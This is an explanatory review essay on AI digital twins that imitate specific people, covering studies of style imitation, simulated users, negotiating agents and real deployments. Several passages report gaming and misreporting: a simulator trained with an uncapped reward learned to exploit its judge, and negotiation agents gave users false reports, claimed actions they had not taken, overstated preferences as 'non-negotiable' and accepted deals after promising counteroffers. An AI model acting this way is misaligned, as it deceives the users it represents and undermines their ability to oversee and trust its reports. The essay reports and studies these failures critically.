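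*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that a model's own style can outweigh everything in its prompt. Sawant had the open model Qwen 3 32B write as 50 different bloggers and used the same authorship model to compare the results with the bloggers' own posts. Average similarity was 0.76 between posts by the same blogger and 0.63 between posts by two different bloggers. The imitations reached at most 0.51 similarity to their target blogger, which is lower than the average between two different bloggers. Qwen scored 0.48 with no information about the blogger. The imitations differed from one another in ways that reflected their targets, but all of them still read like Qwen.

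Sawant concludes that closing the gap probably requires fine-tuning, which fits what the volunteer's friends preferred. The study also shows why a language model makes a poor judge of style. When the judge checked for an author's typical traits, it found 54 percent of them in one set of imitations but only 43 percent in the authors' real posts. Those imitations were based on a style profile that another language model had produced in much the same way as the judge had produced its checklist.

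Cleaning up an archive to protect privacy may remove much of what makes an imitation convincing. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 people compared a real Twitter reply with a model's. When the model had seen the original conversation, seven people preferred the real reply and five preferred the model's. When the researchers had first removed slang, filler words and personal details, 14 preferred the real reply and nobody preferred the model's. The test was tiny, so the result is only suggestive.

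Having Nora correct the drafts only partly solves the problem. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people edit AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apologies, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style, but the results were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. Participants still considered the edited texts authentic. The drafts were not personalized, so a good twin would give people a better start. Even so, Nora's approval is weak evidence that a message sounds like her.

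### Employees and their chief executive

In *The Wade Test* (2024), Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand trained a model on a chief executive's past communications and asked employees who knew him at work which replies were really his. The test is named after him. According to the blog post *How Would We Feel If The CEO We Thought We Were Talking …*, the records included emails and Slack messages, and the ten questions came from a session with new hires. Of the company's 800 employees, 105 took part, and about nine in ten of them had worked there for at least three years.

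The employees were right 59 percent of the time, only somewhat better than guessing. They recognized 61 percent of the real replies and 57 percent of the model's. This looks like a much better imitation than the volunteer's twins, but the task was probably easier. A chief executive answering new employees writes in a fairly formal, predictable way, and most employees know him less well than the volunteer's friends knew the volunteer. The test also measured only whether employees could spot the model, not whether its answers matched what he would have decided.

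Employees rated a reply as less helpful if they believed the AI had written it, even when the chief executive had written it. Choudhury and colleagues found the same in a second study, in which they labeled statements by other chief executives and by models imitating them as AI or human. If Daniel learns that Nora sometimes uses an agent, he may therefore think less of messages she wrote herself.

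### Training a model to pass as the user

Developers can also use a Turing test to train a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave a small model a person's earlier messages and the current conversation, and had it write four candidate replies. A much larger model compared each candidate with the real reply and scored it from 1 (the real reply is more likely to be the person's) to 7 (the candidate is). Training then made high-scoring replies more likely, using this reward:

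reward = (min(score, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A score of 4, where the judge can't decide, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so the model gains little by seeming more human than the real person. In early experiments without this cap, it learned to exploit the judge that way.

The researchers tested the model on people who were not in its training data. Human judges saw a person's history and two replies, and chose the one they thought was real. For conversations with AI assistants, they picked the trained model's reply 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a model rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit, they picked the trained model's reply 50 percent of the time and the other model's 52 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

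This system models individuals in the sense that one shared model receives each person's own history. But the judges were strangers, so a reply can win by sounding human even if it doesn't sound like this person. GPT-5 did badly on the automated version of the test because its replies were wordy and cautious, like an assistant's. A reply can also pass without the right content, so the reward does little to discourage convincing replies with the wrong answer. On 100 people from another dataset, the trained model's replies scored only 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to what the person had really said, up from 0.18 before the reward training.

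### Customers who lose interest

Some message archives also record what the person did next. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a match for a grown child. The customer paid in 793 of these conversations. Chen stopped a sample of the conversations at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one.

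A second model rated how close each message was to a purchase, from 0 for resistance to 4 for deciding to buy. For customers who later paid, the simulated messages scored on average only 0.09 points higher than the real ones, compared with 0.40 points higher for those who never paid. Real non-buyers resisted in 25 percent of their messages, compared with 14 percent for their simulations, and weighed up the offer in 22 percent, compared with 40 percent. The simulations kept asking about the price when the real customers had said they were busy or stopped replying, but they did not invent purchases.

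The study tests simulations of customers in general rather than digital twins, because the model knew a customer's demographic details and the conversation so far but had no earlier messages by that person. It is still relevant to Nora because the error comes from the base model's tendencies, and her twin would start with the same ones. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient reduced the average error to a fifth, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. The simulated customers became less interested whether or not the real customers went on to pay. Similarly, telling Nora's agent to decline more invitations could make it refuse ones she wants.

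The agent might be able to learn from Nora's archive which invitations those are. Chen's study did not test this, and the way message data is usually prepared makes it harder. Guo and colleagues paired messages with replies using a five-minute window, which probably excludes many replies that Nora would think over for a day, and all the messages she would never answer. *TwinVoice* removed Telegram messages of fewer than five tokens, a filter that would delete "Sorry, can't". Messages this short reveal little about style, but people often use them to turn each other down.

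### What Nora never typed

If Daniel messages Nora an invitation to speak and she declines in person, her chat history contains the invitation but not her answer. A developer can add calendars and call transcripts, but unrecorded conversations will still be missing.

Message archives often leave out the reasons for a person's decisions. "Can't make Thursday, sorry!" accurately records that Nora declined, but she could be travelling, dislike the organizer or have given up evening events altogether. Each reason predicts a different answer to the next invitation. People often leave out the real reason to be polite, so a longer archive may only add more excuses, whereas an interviewer could at least ask Nora why she declined.

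Nora also writes differently to different people. She might send her sister three words and a joke, and her manager two careful paragraphs. A model fine-tuned on all her messages, without labels showing who received each one, learns a mixture of styles that may suit neither reader. The Individual Turing Test could not detect this problem, because its questions had no particular sender and all the judges saw the same replies. Wang, Tripto and colleagues also studied each author in only one genre, because they had no collection in which the same people wrote in several.

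*TwinVoice* includes messages that Telegram users wrote in other channels, but it uses them as extra memory for the model and doesn't test whether the model adapts to the reader. Retrieving only what Nora has written to Daniel would improve the tone, but it would miss her reason for refusing, which is in a message to her sister.

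## What happens when an agent meets, negotiates or votes for a person

A survey twin only has to answer the question in front of it. An agent that acts for Nora has to deal with someone who replies, and any reply can raise a question that nobody prepared it for. Suppose Daniel now offers her a choice of slots for his panel. Nora would happily speak at lunchtime, would rather avoid Fridays, and has given up evening events altogether. Her agent could fail her in three ways:

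- **Not knowing the preference.** Nothing in its records shows that she has given up evenings, so it accepts a 7 p.m. slot.
- **Misstating the preference.** It tells Daniel that she never works on Fridays, when she only prefers other days.
- **Pursuing the preference badly.** It correctly asks for lunchtime, but when Daniel's agent proposes the evening again, it gives in.

More records about Nora would help only if the agent doesn't know her preference. They would not stop it from exaggerating her wishes or giving in too soon.

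### Rehearsed conversations with strangers

Ye and colleagues tested twins in conversations whose real outcome they knew. They used recordings of 1,656 video calls between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long, after which people rated how much they liked their partner from 1 to 7. They set aside 355 calls between 710 different people and gave each person's twin a persona containing the person's age, sex, education and personality scores, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from the person's other calls. The twins of each pair then talked as if meeting for the first time, four times in each of four versions, for a total of 5,680 conversations.

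A language model then read each conversation with one partner's persona in its prompt and answered the liking question as that person. Instead of taking a single number, the researchers used the probability p that the model assigned to each rating:

expected rating = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 7 × p(7)

They averaged the two partners' expected ratings and compared the result with the average of the real ratings. The table shows how well this worked for the most basic version of the twins and for other prediction methods.

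| What the prediction used | Correlation with how much the pair liked each other |
|---|---|
| Personas, no conversation | 0.218 |
| Questionnaires from both people | 0.242 |
| Rehearsed conversation | 0.277 |
| Real conversation | 0.321 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from both people's other calls | 0.330 |

The rehearsals predicted liking almost as well as the real calls did, and the difference is within the margin of error. A conventional statistical model based on how people had rated, and been rated by, their other partners did slightly better than either. But the rehearsals contained some information that this model lacked. After the researchers removed everything the model could predict, the rehearsals still had a correlation of 0.16 with real liking, compared with 0.19 for the real calls.

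All these correlations are modest, partly because the strangers rated each other generously, at an average of 6 out of 7, which leaves little variation to predict.

### Swapping the persona or the conversation

The model that rates a rehearsal sees both a persona and a conversation, and its prediction could come from either, so Ye and colleagues tested each separately. The correlation fell to near zero (−0.04 for rehearsals and 0.09 for real calls) when they substituted another pair's conversation. Most of the correlation remained when they substituted another person's persona or removed the persona entirely.

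The rating model therefore got its useful information from the conversation between this specific pair of twins. The personas still mattered because they shaped that conversation. The swaps also make it unlikely that the model was relying on recordings memorized in training, since the rehearsals were new text.

### Which of the two liked the other more

A model can predict that two people will get along just from signs that their conversation went well. Nora would want to know whether she in particular would like this stranger. Ye and colleagues tested this on the 223 pairs in which one person liked the other more than they were liked back. The twins identified that person in only 53 to 54 percent of pairs, which could be luck. Picking whoever had given higher ratings in other calls was right in 56 percent.

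The twins' ratings correlated at 0.23 to 0.24 with their owners' ratings, while the strangers' ratings of each other correlated at about 0.25. Nora could therefore predict her own opinion of a stranger about as well from the stranger's opinion of her as from her twin's rating. The twins were also much harsher than people, giving average ratings of 4.3 to 4.5.

The researchers told each twin its owner's average rating from other calls. This nearly halved the error, but mostly because the twin moved its answers towards that number. When they gave a twin another person's average instead, the correlation between its answers and its owner's ratings fell from 0.28 to almost zero.

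Ye and colleagues got better predictions from the same information with a small statistical model. They trained it on 574 other real calls to combine a twin's answers to seven questions, such as whether it had enjoyed the call, with the owner's questionnaire and past ratings. For rehearsals, the model raised the correlation with mutual liking to 0.378. But it correctly told who liked whom more about 61 percent of the time, with or without the twin's answers. It had learned how generously each person rates, but one to three past ratings per person were too few to show whom they like.

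This happens mainly because the agent lacks information about the user's preferences. Nora's persona describes her but contains little about what she looks for in other people. Similarly, the interviews in Su and colleagues' dilemma study described people without showing how they would choose.

### More like the owner, but worse at conversation

The other three versions of the twins were meant to sound more like their owners. One was fine-tuned on everyone's speech, another used a steering vector (a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push it towards one person's way of talking), and the third used both. In the researchers' planned test, the combined version predicted liking no better than the basic twins. In a second, exploratory round, it did clearly worse, with a correlation of 0.094 compared with 0.277 for the basic twins.

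A possible reason is that the fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70 percent of the transcribed conversations, while the basic twins did so in 6 percent and real people never did. The steering vectors also did not improve predictions of a person's speech. So these methods damaged the conversations without making the twins much more like their owners, and the study can't show whether a good imitation would help.

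### From small talk to bargaining

In a smaller pilot, Ye and colleagues used 1,030 pairs of people who had bargained over camping supplies. The same kind of model predicted how much they liked each other afterwards with a correlation of 0.523 when given the real negotiation, but only 0.159 when given one between their twins. A conventional model using only information from before the negotiation reached 0.227. The twins' negotiation lost most of the information in the real one, whereas their small talk had been nearly as informative as the real conversation and the hard part was judging it.

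When an agent negotiates for real, its deal takes effect, so whether the user would want that deal matters more than in a rehearsal, which only needs to resemble what would have happened. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the company, which develops Claude, let agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how the agent should behave. The agents then traded in Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees later honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

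All three kinds of failure seem to have occurred. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had his taste exactly right but apparently lacked the information that he already had that snowboard. Another agent was arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and excused a late reply by saying it had been busy "moving into my new place". Anthropic describes the details in that conversation as invented.

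The clearest evidence is about how well the agents pursued their users' interests. Anthropic ran the market four times, and in two runs it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one comparison, the same buyer bought the same broken bicycle for $38 from a Haiku agent and $65 from an Opus agent.

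The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals 4.05 on average when Opus represented them and 4.06 when Haiku did. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. They could see their own deals but had no good way to know what a better negotiator would have achieved.

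### What people can pass on through instructions

Some of the employees asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the selling price after accounting for asking prices, or what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews, so the agents' results reflected people's stated prices rather than the negotiating style they requested.

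An experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra seems to support the opposite conclusion. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated for them, and the results varied more than those of negotiations between humans. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also cites the experiment as evidence that differences between people persist when agents negotiate for them.

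The two findings are compatible if a prompt's limits, prices and priorities matter more than its tone. But more varied results don't mean that agents imitate their users more faithfully. If a gentle person writes a clumsy prompt and gets a ruthless agent, the results become more varied but less like what she would have negotiated herself. Some of the variation may reflect how well people write prompts, which has little to do with how they negotiate.

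In *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic followed up with a more controlled market, in which employees at six offices brought books to give away. Each person chatted with Claude for five minutes about their reading, and an agent then traded for a book they might enjoy. Participants and their agents also separately ranked ten books. The two rankings put 61 percent of pairs in the same order, or about 27 of the 45 possible pairs, compared with 22 or 23 for a random ranking.

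The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because the agents lacked information about their users. Anthropic then re-ran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. A better model would therefore help someone like Nora bargain, but it could not make up for what she left out of a five-minute chat.

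### When the user is around

Nora might want to stay involved instead of letting her agent negotiate alone. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what difference that makes, using eight models and seven games, such as selling a bicycle or splitting $100. In half of the 11,200 negotiations, no user was present, and each agent had its user's preferences in its prompt. In the other half, another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played one side's user, who briefed the agent, answered its questions and had to approve the final deal.

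The researchers also tested a user who took part only in the briefing and one who answered everything with phrases such as "I'll leave it to you". The table compares these conditions.

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Agent misbehaves towards its own user | Agent misbehaves towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (baseline) | not possible | 2.6% |
| Present but passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
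| Active in the briefing only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

Users improved the deals by giving the agent useful input, and a passive user did not improve them. But even a passive user's presence was enough to cause much of the misbehaviour, which included false reports, claims about actions the agent had not taken, and baseless pressure to hurry. Misbehaving agents did not get better deals.

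The agents also became more likely to present a soft preference as a fixed limit, which Pan and colleagues call preference hardening. This happened in 2.9 percent of negotiations without a user and 17.4 percent of those with an active user. In one case, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher one. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

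Human negotiators bluff like this on purpose, so Pan and colleagues treat hardening as a possible tactic and don't count it as misbehaviour. However, it was only weakly correlated with payouts (0.08). Part of the increase may occur simply because a user who talks about her wishes gives the agent more soft preferences to harden.

Outside a game, hardening has harms that the payout doesn't measure. If Nora's agent tells Daniel she never works on Fridays, he may stop inviting her to Friday events she would have enjoyed. If he later sees her speaking on a Friday, he will think she lied.

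### Approval depends on an honest report

Asking users to approve a deal protects them from a bad one only if the agent describes it correctly. In one negotiation in Pan and colleagues' study, an agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. In another, the agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer but accepted the other side's proposal, then blamed "the system".

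Some models misbehaved towards their users far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 50 percent of negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent.

In a follow-up with four of the models, the researchers removed the final approval step. Misbehaviour towards the user fell from 13.4 to 4.3 percent, probably because an agent asking for approval has to summarize what happened. The drop doesn't justify removing the step, because users would lose the chance to refuse. Letting the user read the whole negotiation did not make the agents more truthful, but it would let a careful person check their reports. It is unclear whether real people would do so, because all the users in the study were simulated.

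### Agreements that disappear

An agent can know what its user wants, state it accurately and still fail to get it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) isolated this problem by giving pairs of agents goals that each model could achieve alone with full information. The two agents shared a supply of resources such as wood and stone, and each had private projects, such as turning three units of wood and two of stone into 50 points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing.

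When the two agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63 percent of the best possible joint result, compared with 18 percent for pairs that could not. But the agents still ordered too much after about a quarter of these conversations. Across the whole study, agents had abandoned an agreement in 42 percent of such failures, according to a language model used as a judge.

Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new order from scratch, without mentioning its own proposal in its private reasoning. In other cases, the agent noticed a more rewarding option after the other party had agreed, and took it. The agents usually still had their goals but lost track of what they had just agreed to do.

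Yao and colleagues then ran 120 more games in which each agent could see all of the other's projects. Misunderstandings about the other side fell from 37.5 to 1 percent of rounds, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8 to 13.8 percent, and pairs reached the best joint result no more often than before. Giving an agent more information doesn't ensure that it keeps its agreements. The models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, are weak by late-2026 standards, so current agents may do better.

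If Nora's agent agrees to meet Daniel at lunchtime and then confirms an evening slot, Daniel will blame Nora. The remedy is to record each agreement outside the conversation and check every later action against it, instead of relying on the model's memory.

### Personas that fade

Agents can also become less like their persona as a conversation goes on, which researchers call persona drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play invented school students with ADHD who tell a friend about their day in 28-turn conversations. After every four turns, a panel of language models rated how strongly the student showed signs of ADHD, on a scale from 0 to 54.

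Without any intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers tried several ways of preventing this:

- A two-sentence reminder to follow the persona slowed the later part of the decline by 22 to 27 percent.
- Repeating the full persona slowed it by 35 to 38 percent.
- Having another model compare the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start, and write a specific correction, slowed it by 87 percent.

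Even with the specific corrections, the average rating fell to 18.9. It also made little difference whether the researchers repeated a fixed prompt on a schedule or only when they detected drift.

These students had no real counterparts, so the study can't show how much a person's behaviour would have varied in the same conversation. Someone who has already described a chaotic morning may have less to say about it later. Still, changes of subject don't seem enough to explain a drop of almost three quarters.

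Leins and colleagues also describe earlier work in which models kept answering direct questions in line with their persona while their behaviour in conversation drifted away from it. Such drift would be hard to detect. If someone asked whether Nora accepts evening events, her agent might correctly answer no, even as its messages to Daniel became increasingly accommodating. The preference would still be in the prompt, but the agent would have begun to misstate it or pursue it badly. The risk is greater for an agent that spends weeks arranging a conference with many people than for one that sends a single reply, because drift takes time to develop.

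### Twelve people who helped to build their agents

Users could in principle catch such errors by helping to design and test their own agents. Fell tried this with 12 people in Britain, using questions about household energy. Each person filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used it to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, Fell updated the description and ran the test again.

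Afterwards, ten of the 12 users strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But when Fell gave the users and their agents a new set of questions, some agents agreed with their users on the direction of every answer, while at least one disagreed on almost all of them.

The agents were also too decisive. People sometimes chose "neither", but their agents never did. During the interviews, one participant complained that her agent's clear yes didn't capture her "50/50 grey area view". An agent that can't represent indecision is risky in a negotiation because it may commit its user before she has made up her mind.

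Fell suggests several reasons for the high trust. The interview usually ended only after the agent had given acceptable answers, so people had mostly seen it succeed. They recognized details they had supplied, and people tend to like things they helped make. They may also have accepted general statements as personal ones, as readers of horoscopes do. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their minds to match it. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine".

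The study had no comparison group of people who didn't help build their agents, so it can't show that participation caused the overtrust. The employees in Project Deal overlooked weak representation after only a short interview, which suggests that people can overtrust an agent without designing it. People's views on unfamiliar energy questions are also unstable. One participant opposed a discounted tariff for poorer households in the interview, so Fell added this to the description. In the later survey, the agent opposed a similar proposal, but the participant was neutral.

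If Nora tests her agent on new invitations, she should write down her own answers before she sees the agent's, because a well-phrased reply might otherwise persuade her.

### Ten thousand ballots

Agents could also take part in group decisions. Jarrett, Pislar and colleagues, in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), fine-tuned language models to represent individuals in a group seeking a statement its members could agree on. This is harder than filling in a ballot, because the agent must respond to wording that its user has never seen. The researchers conclude that training such representatives is feasible, but their case study concerned finding consensus, not binding votes.

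In a vote, it matters a great deal whether the agents' mistakes go in the same direction. Suppose a company asks its 10,000 employees whether to hold more evening events, and 4,500 are in favour and 5,500 against. In one version, every agent has a 30 percent chance of voting the wrong way, whatever its user thinks:

votes in favour = 4,500 × 0.7 + 5,500 × 0.3 = 4,800

The proposal still fails, although about 3,000 agents voted wrongly. In another version, the agents are more accurate but too agreeable. Everyone in favour gets the right vote, but one in five of those against has an agent that votes yes:

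votes in favour = 4,500 + 5,500 × 0.2 = 5,600

Now the agents are right 89 percent of the time instead of 70, and only 1,100 of them make a mistake. But the proposal passes, so the company makes the wrong decision.

Fell's results suggest that shared errors of this kind are a realistic concern. When an agent and its user disagreed about slowing down electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, the agent was always in favour and the user against. Peng and colleagues' twins also had shared leanings, such as towards accepting hiring by algorithm.

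Users who checked their own agents would not easily discover the problem. In the second version of the vote, 8,900 employees would find their ballot correct. The other 1,100 would each find one wrong vote, but they could not tell from their own ballot that all the mistakes had gone the same way.

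## How people already use digital twins of themselves

Outside research, people have begun to let digital twins speak for them, usually relying on their own impression that the twin is good. Jeremy Allaire runs Circle, which issues stablecoins, digital currencies meant to hold a steady value. According to The Star's *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to the AI me* (2026), originally published in The New York Times, he started by building a writing assistant with Claude and giving it his podcast interviews, public writing and a collection of internal communications. The drafts impressed him so much that he opened the bot, the "Jeremy Allaire skill", to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now try an idea on it before they bring it to him.

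Allaire chose to do this, and employees know that they are consulting software. But the evidence that the bot is accurate is weak, because Allaire formed his good opinion of it when he was using it to write drafts. He could read each draft before anyone else did, correct the mistakes and get a sense of how common they were. Now employees read the bot's answers first and have nothing to compare them with. If the bot wrongly tells an employee that Allaire would object to a new product and she drops the idea, neither of them will find out that he would have liked it.

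Employees are unlikely to catch such errors from the wording alone, since staff in the Wade test were only slightly better than chance at telling their chief executive's replies from a model's. Allaire could measure the problem by answering a sample of employees' questions himself before looking at the bot's answers.

### Experts who lend or sell their twins

Several companies now offer digital twins. Delphi turns a person's content and instructions into a chatbot that also speaks in an imitation of their voice. One of its users is Lenny Rachitsky, a product-management podcaster whose newsletter has over 1.2 million subscribers. He refers some people who want his advice to "Lennybot", which has about 100 conversations a day.

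The article's reporter told Lennybot that the customers of her imaginary peanut brittle company were children. It disagreed, saying she was really selling to their parents. This is sensible advice, but most business advisers would give it, and the base model might too, so the conversation isn't evidence that Lennybot responds as Rachitsky himself would. Rachitsky is happy with his twin, though he has become an adviser to Delphi.

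The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people who can't afford her fee to her digital twin. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026), a longer version of the same article, also describes Greg Buzek, whose firm sells research on shops and restaurants to large companies. Since January 2026, individuals have been able to pay $30 a month to discuss some of that research with his twin, "Just Ask Greg AI".

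For these customers, the realistic alternative to the twin is a podcast, a book or no answer. They may be satisfied because the twin is available and cheap, even if its answers often differ from what the expert would say. The owners also save time whether or not the answers are right.

Readers can't tell from reports like these how often the twins are wrong. Suppose that Lennybot misstated Rachitsky's views in one conversation out of 50. That would be two conversations a day, or about 730 a year. Few of the people affected would notice, because they went to the bot to find out what he thought. A journalist who tried it once would have a 98 percent chance of encountering no such error.

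Fidelity matters less in Foundry, an online course for company founders that Harvard Business School launched in April 2026. Students can bring professors' twins into a group chat and practise their pitches on video versions. The twins draw on the school's research as well as each professor's expertise, so they are only partly imitations. Elise Bates, who manages the programme, values them as practice for meetings with real investors, and a tough question is good practice even if that professor would never have asked it.

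### Students who wanted to meet the professor

Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at the same school, offered his twin for student meetings. "That didn't go very well," he told the reporter, because the students wanted to meet Shipley himself. Adam Dorrell, who runs the software company CustomerGauge, trained a twin on about two million words of his content and at first thought it was "like magic". He expected it to answer questions from potential customers and people who wanted his advice, but it never caught on.

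Neither man blamed inaccuracy. A student may come to office hours for encouragement, or so that Shipley will remember her when she needs a reference, and even a perfect imitation couldn't give her that. So neither a twin's unpopularity nor its owner's enthusiasm is good evidence of how accurate it is.

### Clones that read a script

On April 24, 2026, an AI clone of Sam Sidhu, the chief executive of the Pennsylvania bank Customers Bancorp, delivered nearly half an hour of prepared remarks to analysts on the bank's quarterly results. The analysts thought they were listening to Sidhu until he told them about the clone (Burleigh, 2026, *CEO of a $25.9 billion bank had his AI clone lead*). He meant to demonstrate the bank's commitment to AI.

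*Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that one analyst said she was still recovering from the shock, and that the bank's finance chief assured everyone that his own presentation "was me the whole time". Revealing a clone late gives listeners reason to doubt the other speakers too.

The call is good evidence that a cloned voice can pass as real during a long presentation to professionals who have no reason to be suspicious. But the clone read a prepared text and Sidhu took the analysts' questions himself, so the call gives no evidence that the clone could have answered for him. Sidhu called it a first for a public company's earnings call, though Burleigh reports that Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, had already used an AI double on one.

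The Swiss bank UBS uses clones in a similarly limited way. According to Finextra, analysts record their face and voice in a studio, a language model writes a script from their research reports, and their avatar performs it on video. The Daily Upside reports that only 36 of roughly 700 analysts had opted in, and that UBS tells clients they are watching an avatar. *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* (Prakash, 2025) describes considerable interest from clients. The analysts have already published the opinions their avatars present, so the main risk is that the script distorts those opinions, which an analyst can check by reading it.

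It is harder for people to check what their avatar says when it speaks a language they don't know. At the cloud storage company Wasabi, a marketing executive used her avatar to address the sales team in Tokyo in Japanese. The company's chief marketing officer sent a video of his avatar to present at a board meeting he couldn't attend. A colleague who makes these avatars described them to The New York Times as a fun way of being absent, but a recorded video can't respond to a board member's objections.

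### A politician's cautious chatbot

In August 2025, the British member of parliament Mark Sewards launched "AI Mark", a digital twin that voters could question, so that people in his constituency could reach him at any hour (Min, 2025, *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot*). Sewards writes in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* that the head of Neural Voice, an AI company in his constituency, suggested the idea. According to PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, he adopted it mainly to support that company and doesn't use it for casework, the help that MPs give to individual constituents.

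Mark Sewards's bot speaks in a voice very like his and introduces itself as "AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley", which discloses that it is an AI but also claims his office. In several conversations with a Washington Post reporter, described in The Nightly, it made no missteps but was sometimes clunky and evasive. When asked which issues mattered most to his constituents, it said it didn't have that information. eWeek's *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* reports that it declined to discuss the death penalty, the prime minister, other MPs or Donald Trump, and that The Guardian found it had trouble transcribing one person's questions.

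AI Mark probably avoided mistakes partly by refusing to answer. Refusing is safer than inventing a story about a party, as the Scientific American reporter's twin did, but voters often want to know exactly where their MP stands on issues such as the death penalty. Evaluations should therefore count refusals as well as errors, because otherwise the twin that avoids the most questions will look the most faithful. Sewards himself judged the results predictable and useful.

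### Imitations of the boss

At Uber, some teams built a twin of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, without his involvement. He heard about it from an employee, he said on a podcast quoted in Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026). The teams present their slides to "Dara AI" before presenting them to him. Its makers have reportedly copied his feedback style and how he makes decisions but haven't shared their code with him, according to FutureParty's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Has A Digital Double*.

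Khosrowshahi seems pleased and says that presentations reach him "beautifully honed", but any critical reader might have improved the slides. Ordinary work rarely allows a proper test of a twin, but this case does, because the real Khosrowshahi reviews the same presentation soon afterwards. A team could write down the twin's objections, compare them with his, and check whether a generic "demanding executive" would have predicted his equally well. The comparison would favour the twin somewhat, since the teams have already fixed whatever it complained about.

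The crypto exchange Coinbase is testing agents modelled on two former executives, Fred Ehrsam and Balaji Srinivasan, according to The Block's *Coinbase tests AI agents that offer high-level feedback to staff*. "Fred" gives strategic feedback, and the company describes "Balaji" as an "agent of chaos and creativity". Each agent has a job as well as a person to imitate, and it can do that job well by exaggerating one side of the person.

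The payments company Klarna deliberately made a twin that was unlike its owner. During budget cuts, its marketing chief, David Sandström, set up a phone line on which employees could complain to an AI version of his voice. Entrepreneur's *Have a Complaint?* reports that he designed it to be consistently agreeable and quick to apologize because he no longer wanted to hear "the whining" in meetings. Employees knew they were calling an AI, so he didn't trick them, but it is unclear how much an apology in his voice means when he would not have given it himself. Sandström judged the line by whether meetings became more focused, and a faithful twin might have done worse by that standard.

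Meta's AI twin of Mark Zuckerberg is meant to make employees feel more connected to him. The company is training it on his mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking about strategy, according to The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. Zuckerberg is helping to test it, which helps because he knows what he would have answered. The project was at an early stage in April 2026. Meta already lets online creators build AI versions of themselves to chat with their fans.

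### Colleagues turned into skills

Chief executives usually decide for themselves whether to have a twin, but ordinary employees may not get to choose, because a co-worker can make one from their messages. On March 30, 2026, a Chinese developer published *colleague.skill*, a free program for turning a co-worker into a "skill", meaning a reusable package of instructions for an AI agent. The World of Chinese (2026) reports that the user uploads the colleague's emails, messages and documents from the office apps Feishu and DingTalk, screenshots from the chat app WeChat, and a little context.

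City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* reports that the project also comes with ready-made personalities such as "ByteDance style" and "old-school state enterprise". These presets give the twin the stereotype of a company's employees, much as demographic personas give survey twins the stereotype of an age group or party. A former co-worker may find the result amusingly familiar even if it is nothing like the person it is meant to copy.

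Within five days, more than 10,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. But a star is only a bookmark, and many people were sharing a joke. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* describes the project as a meme among young workers who fear for their jobs. The project's popularity is therefore better evidence of that fear than of how many companies have copied their staff.

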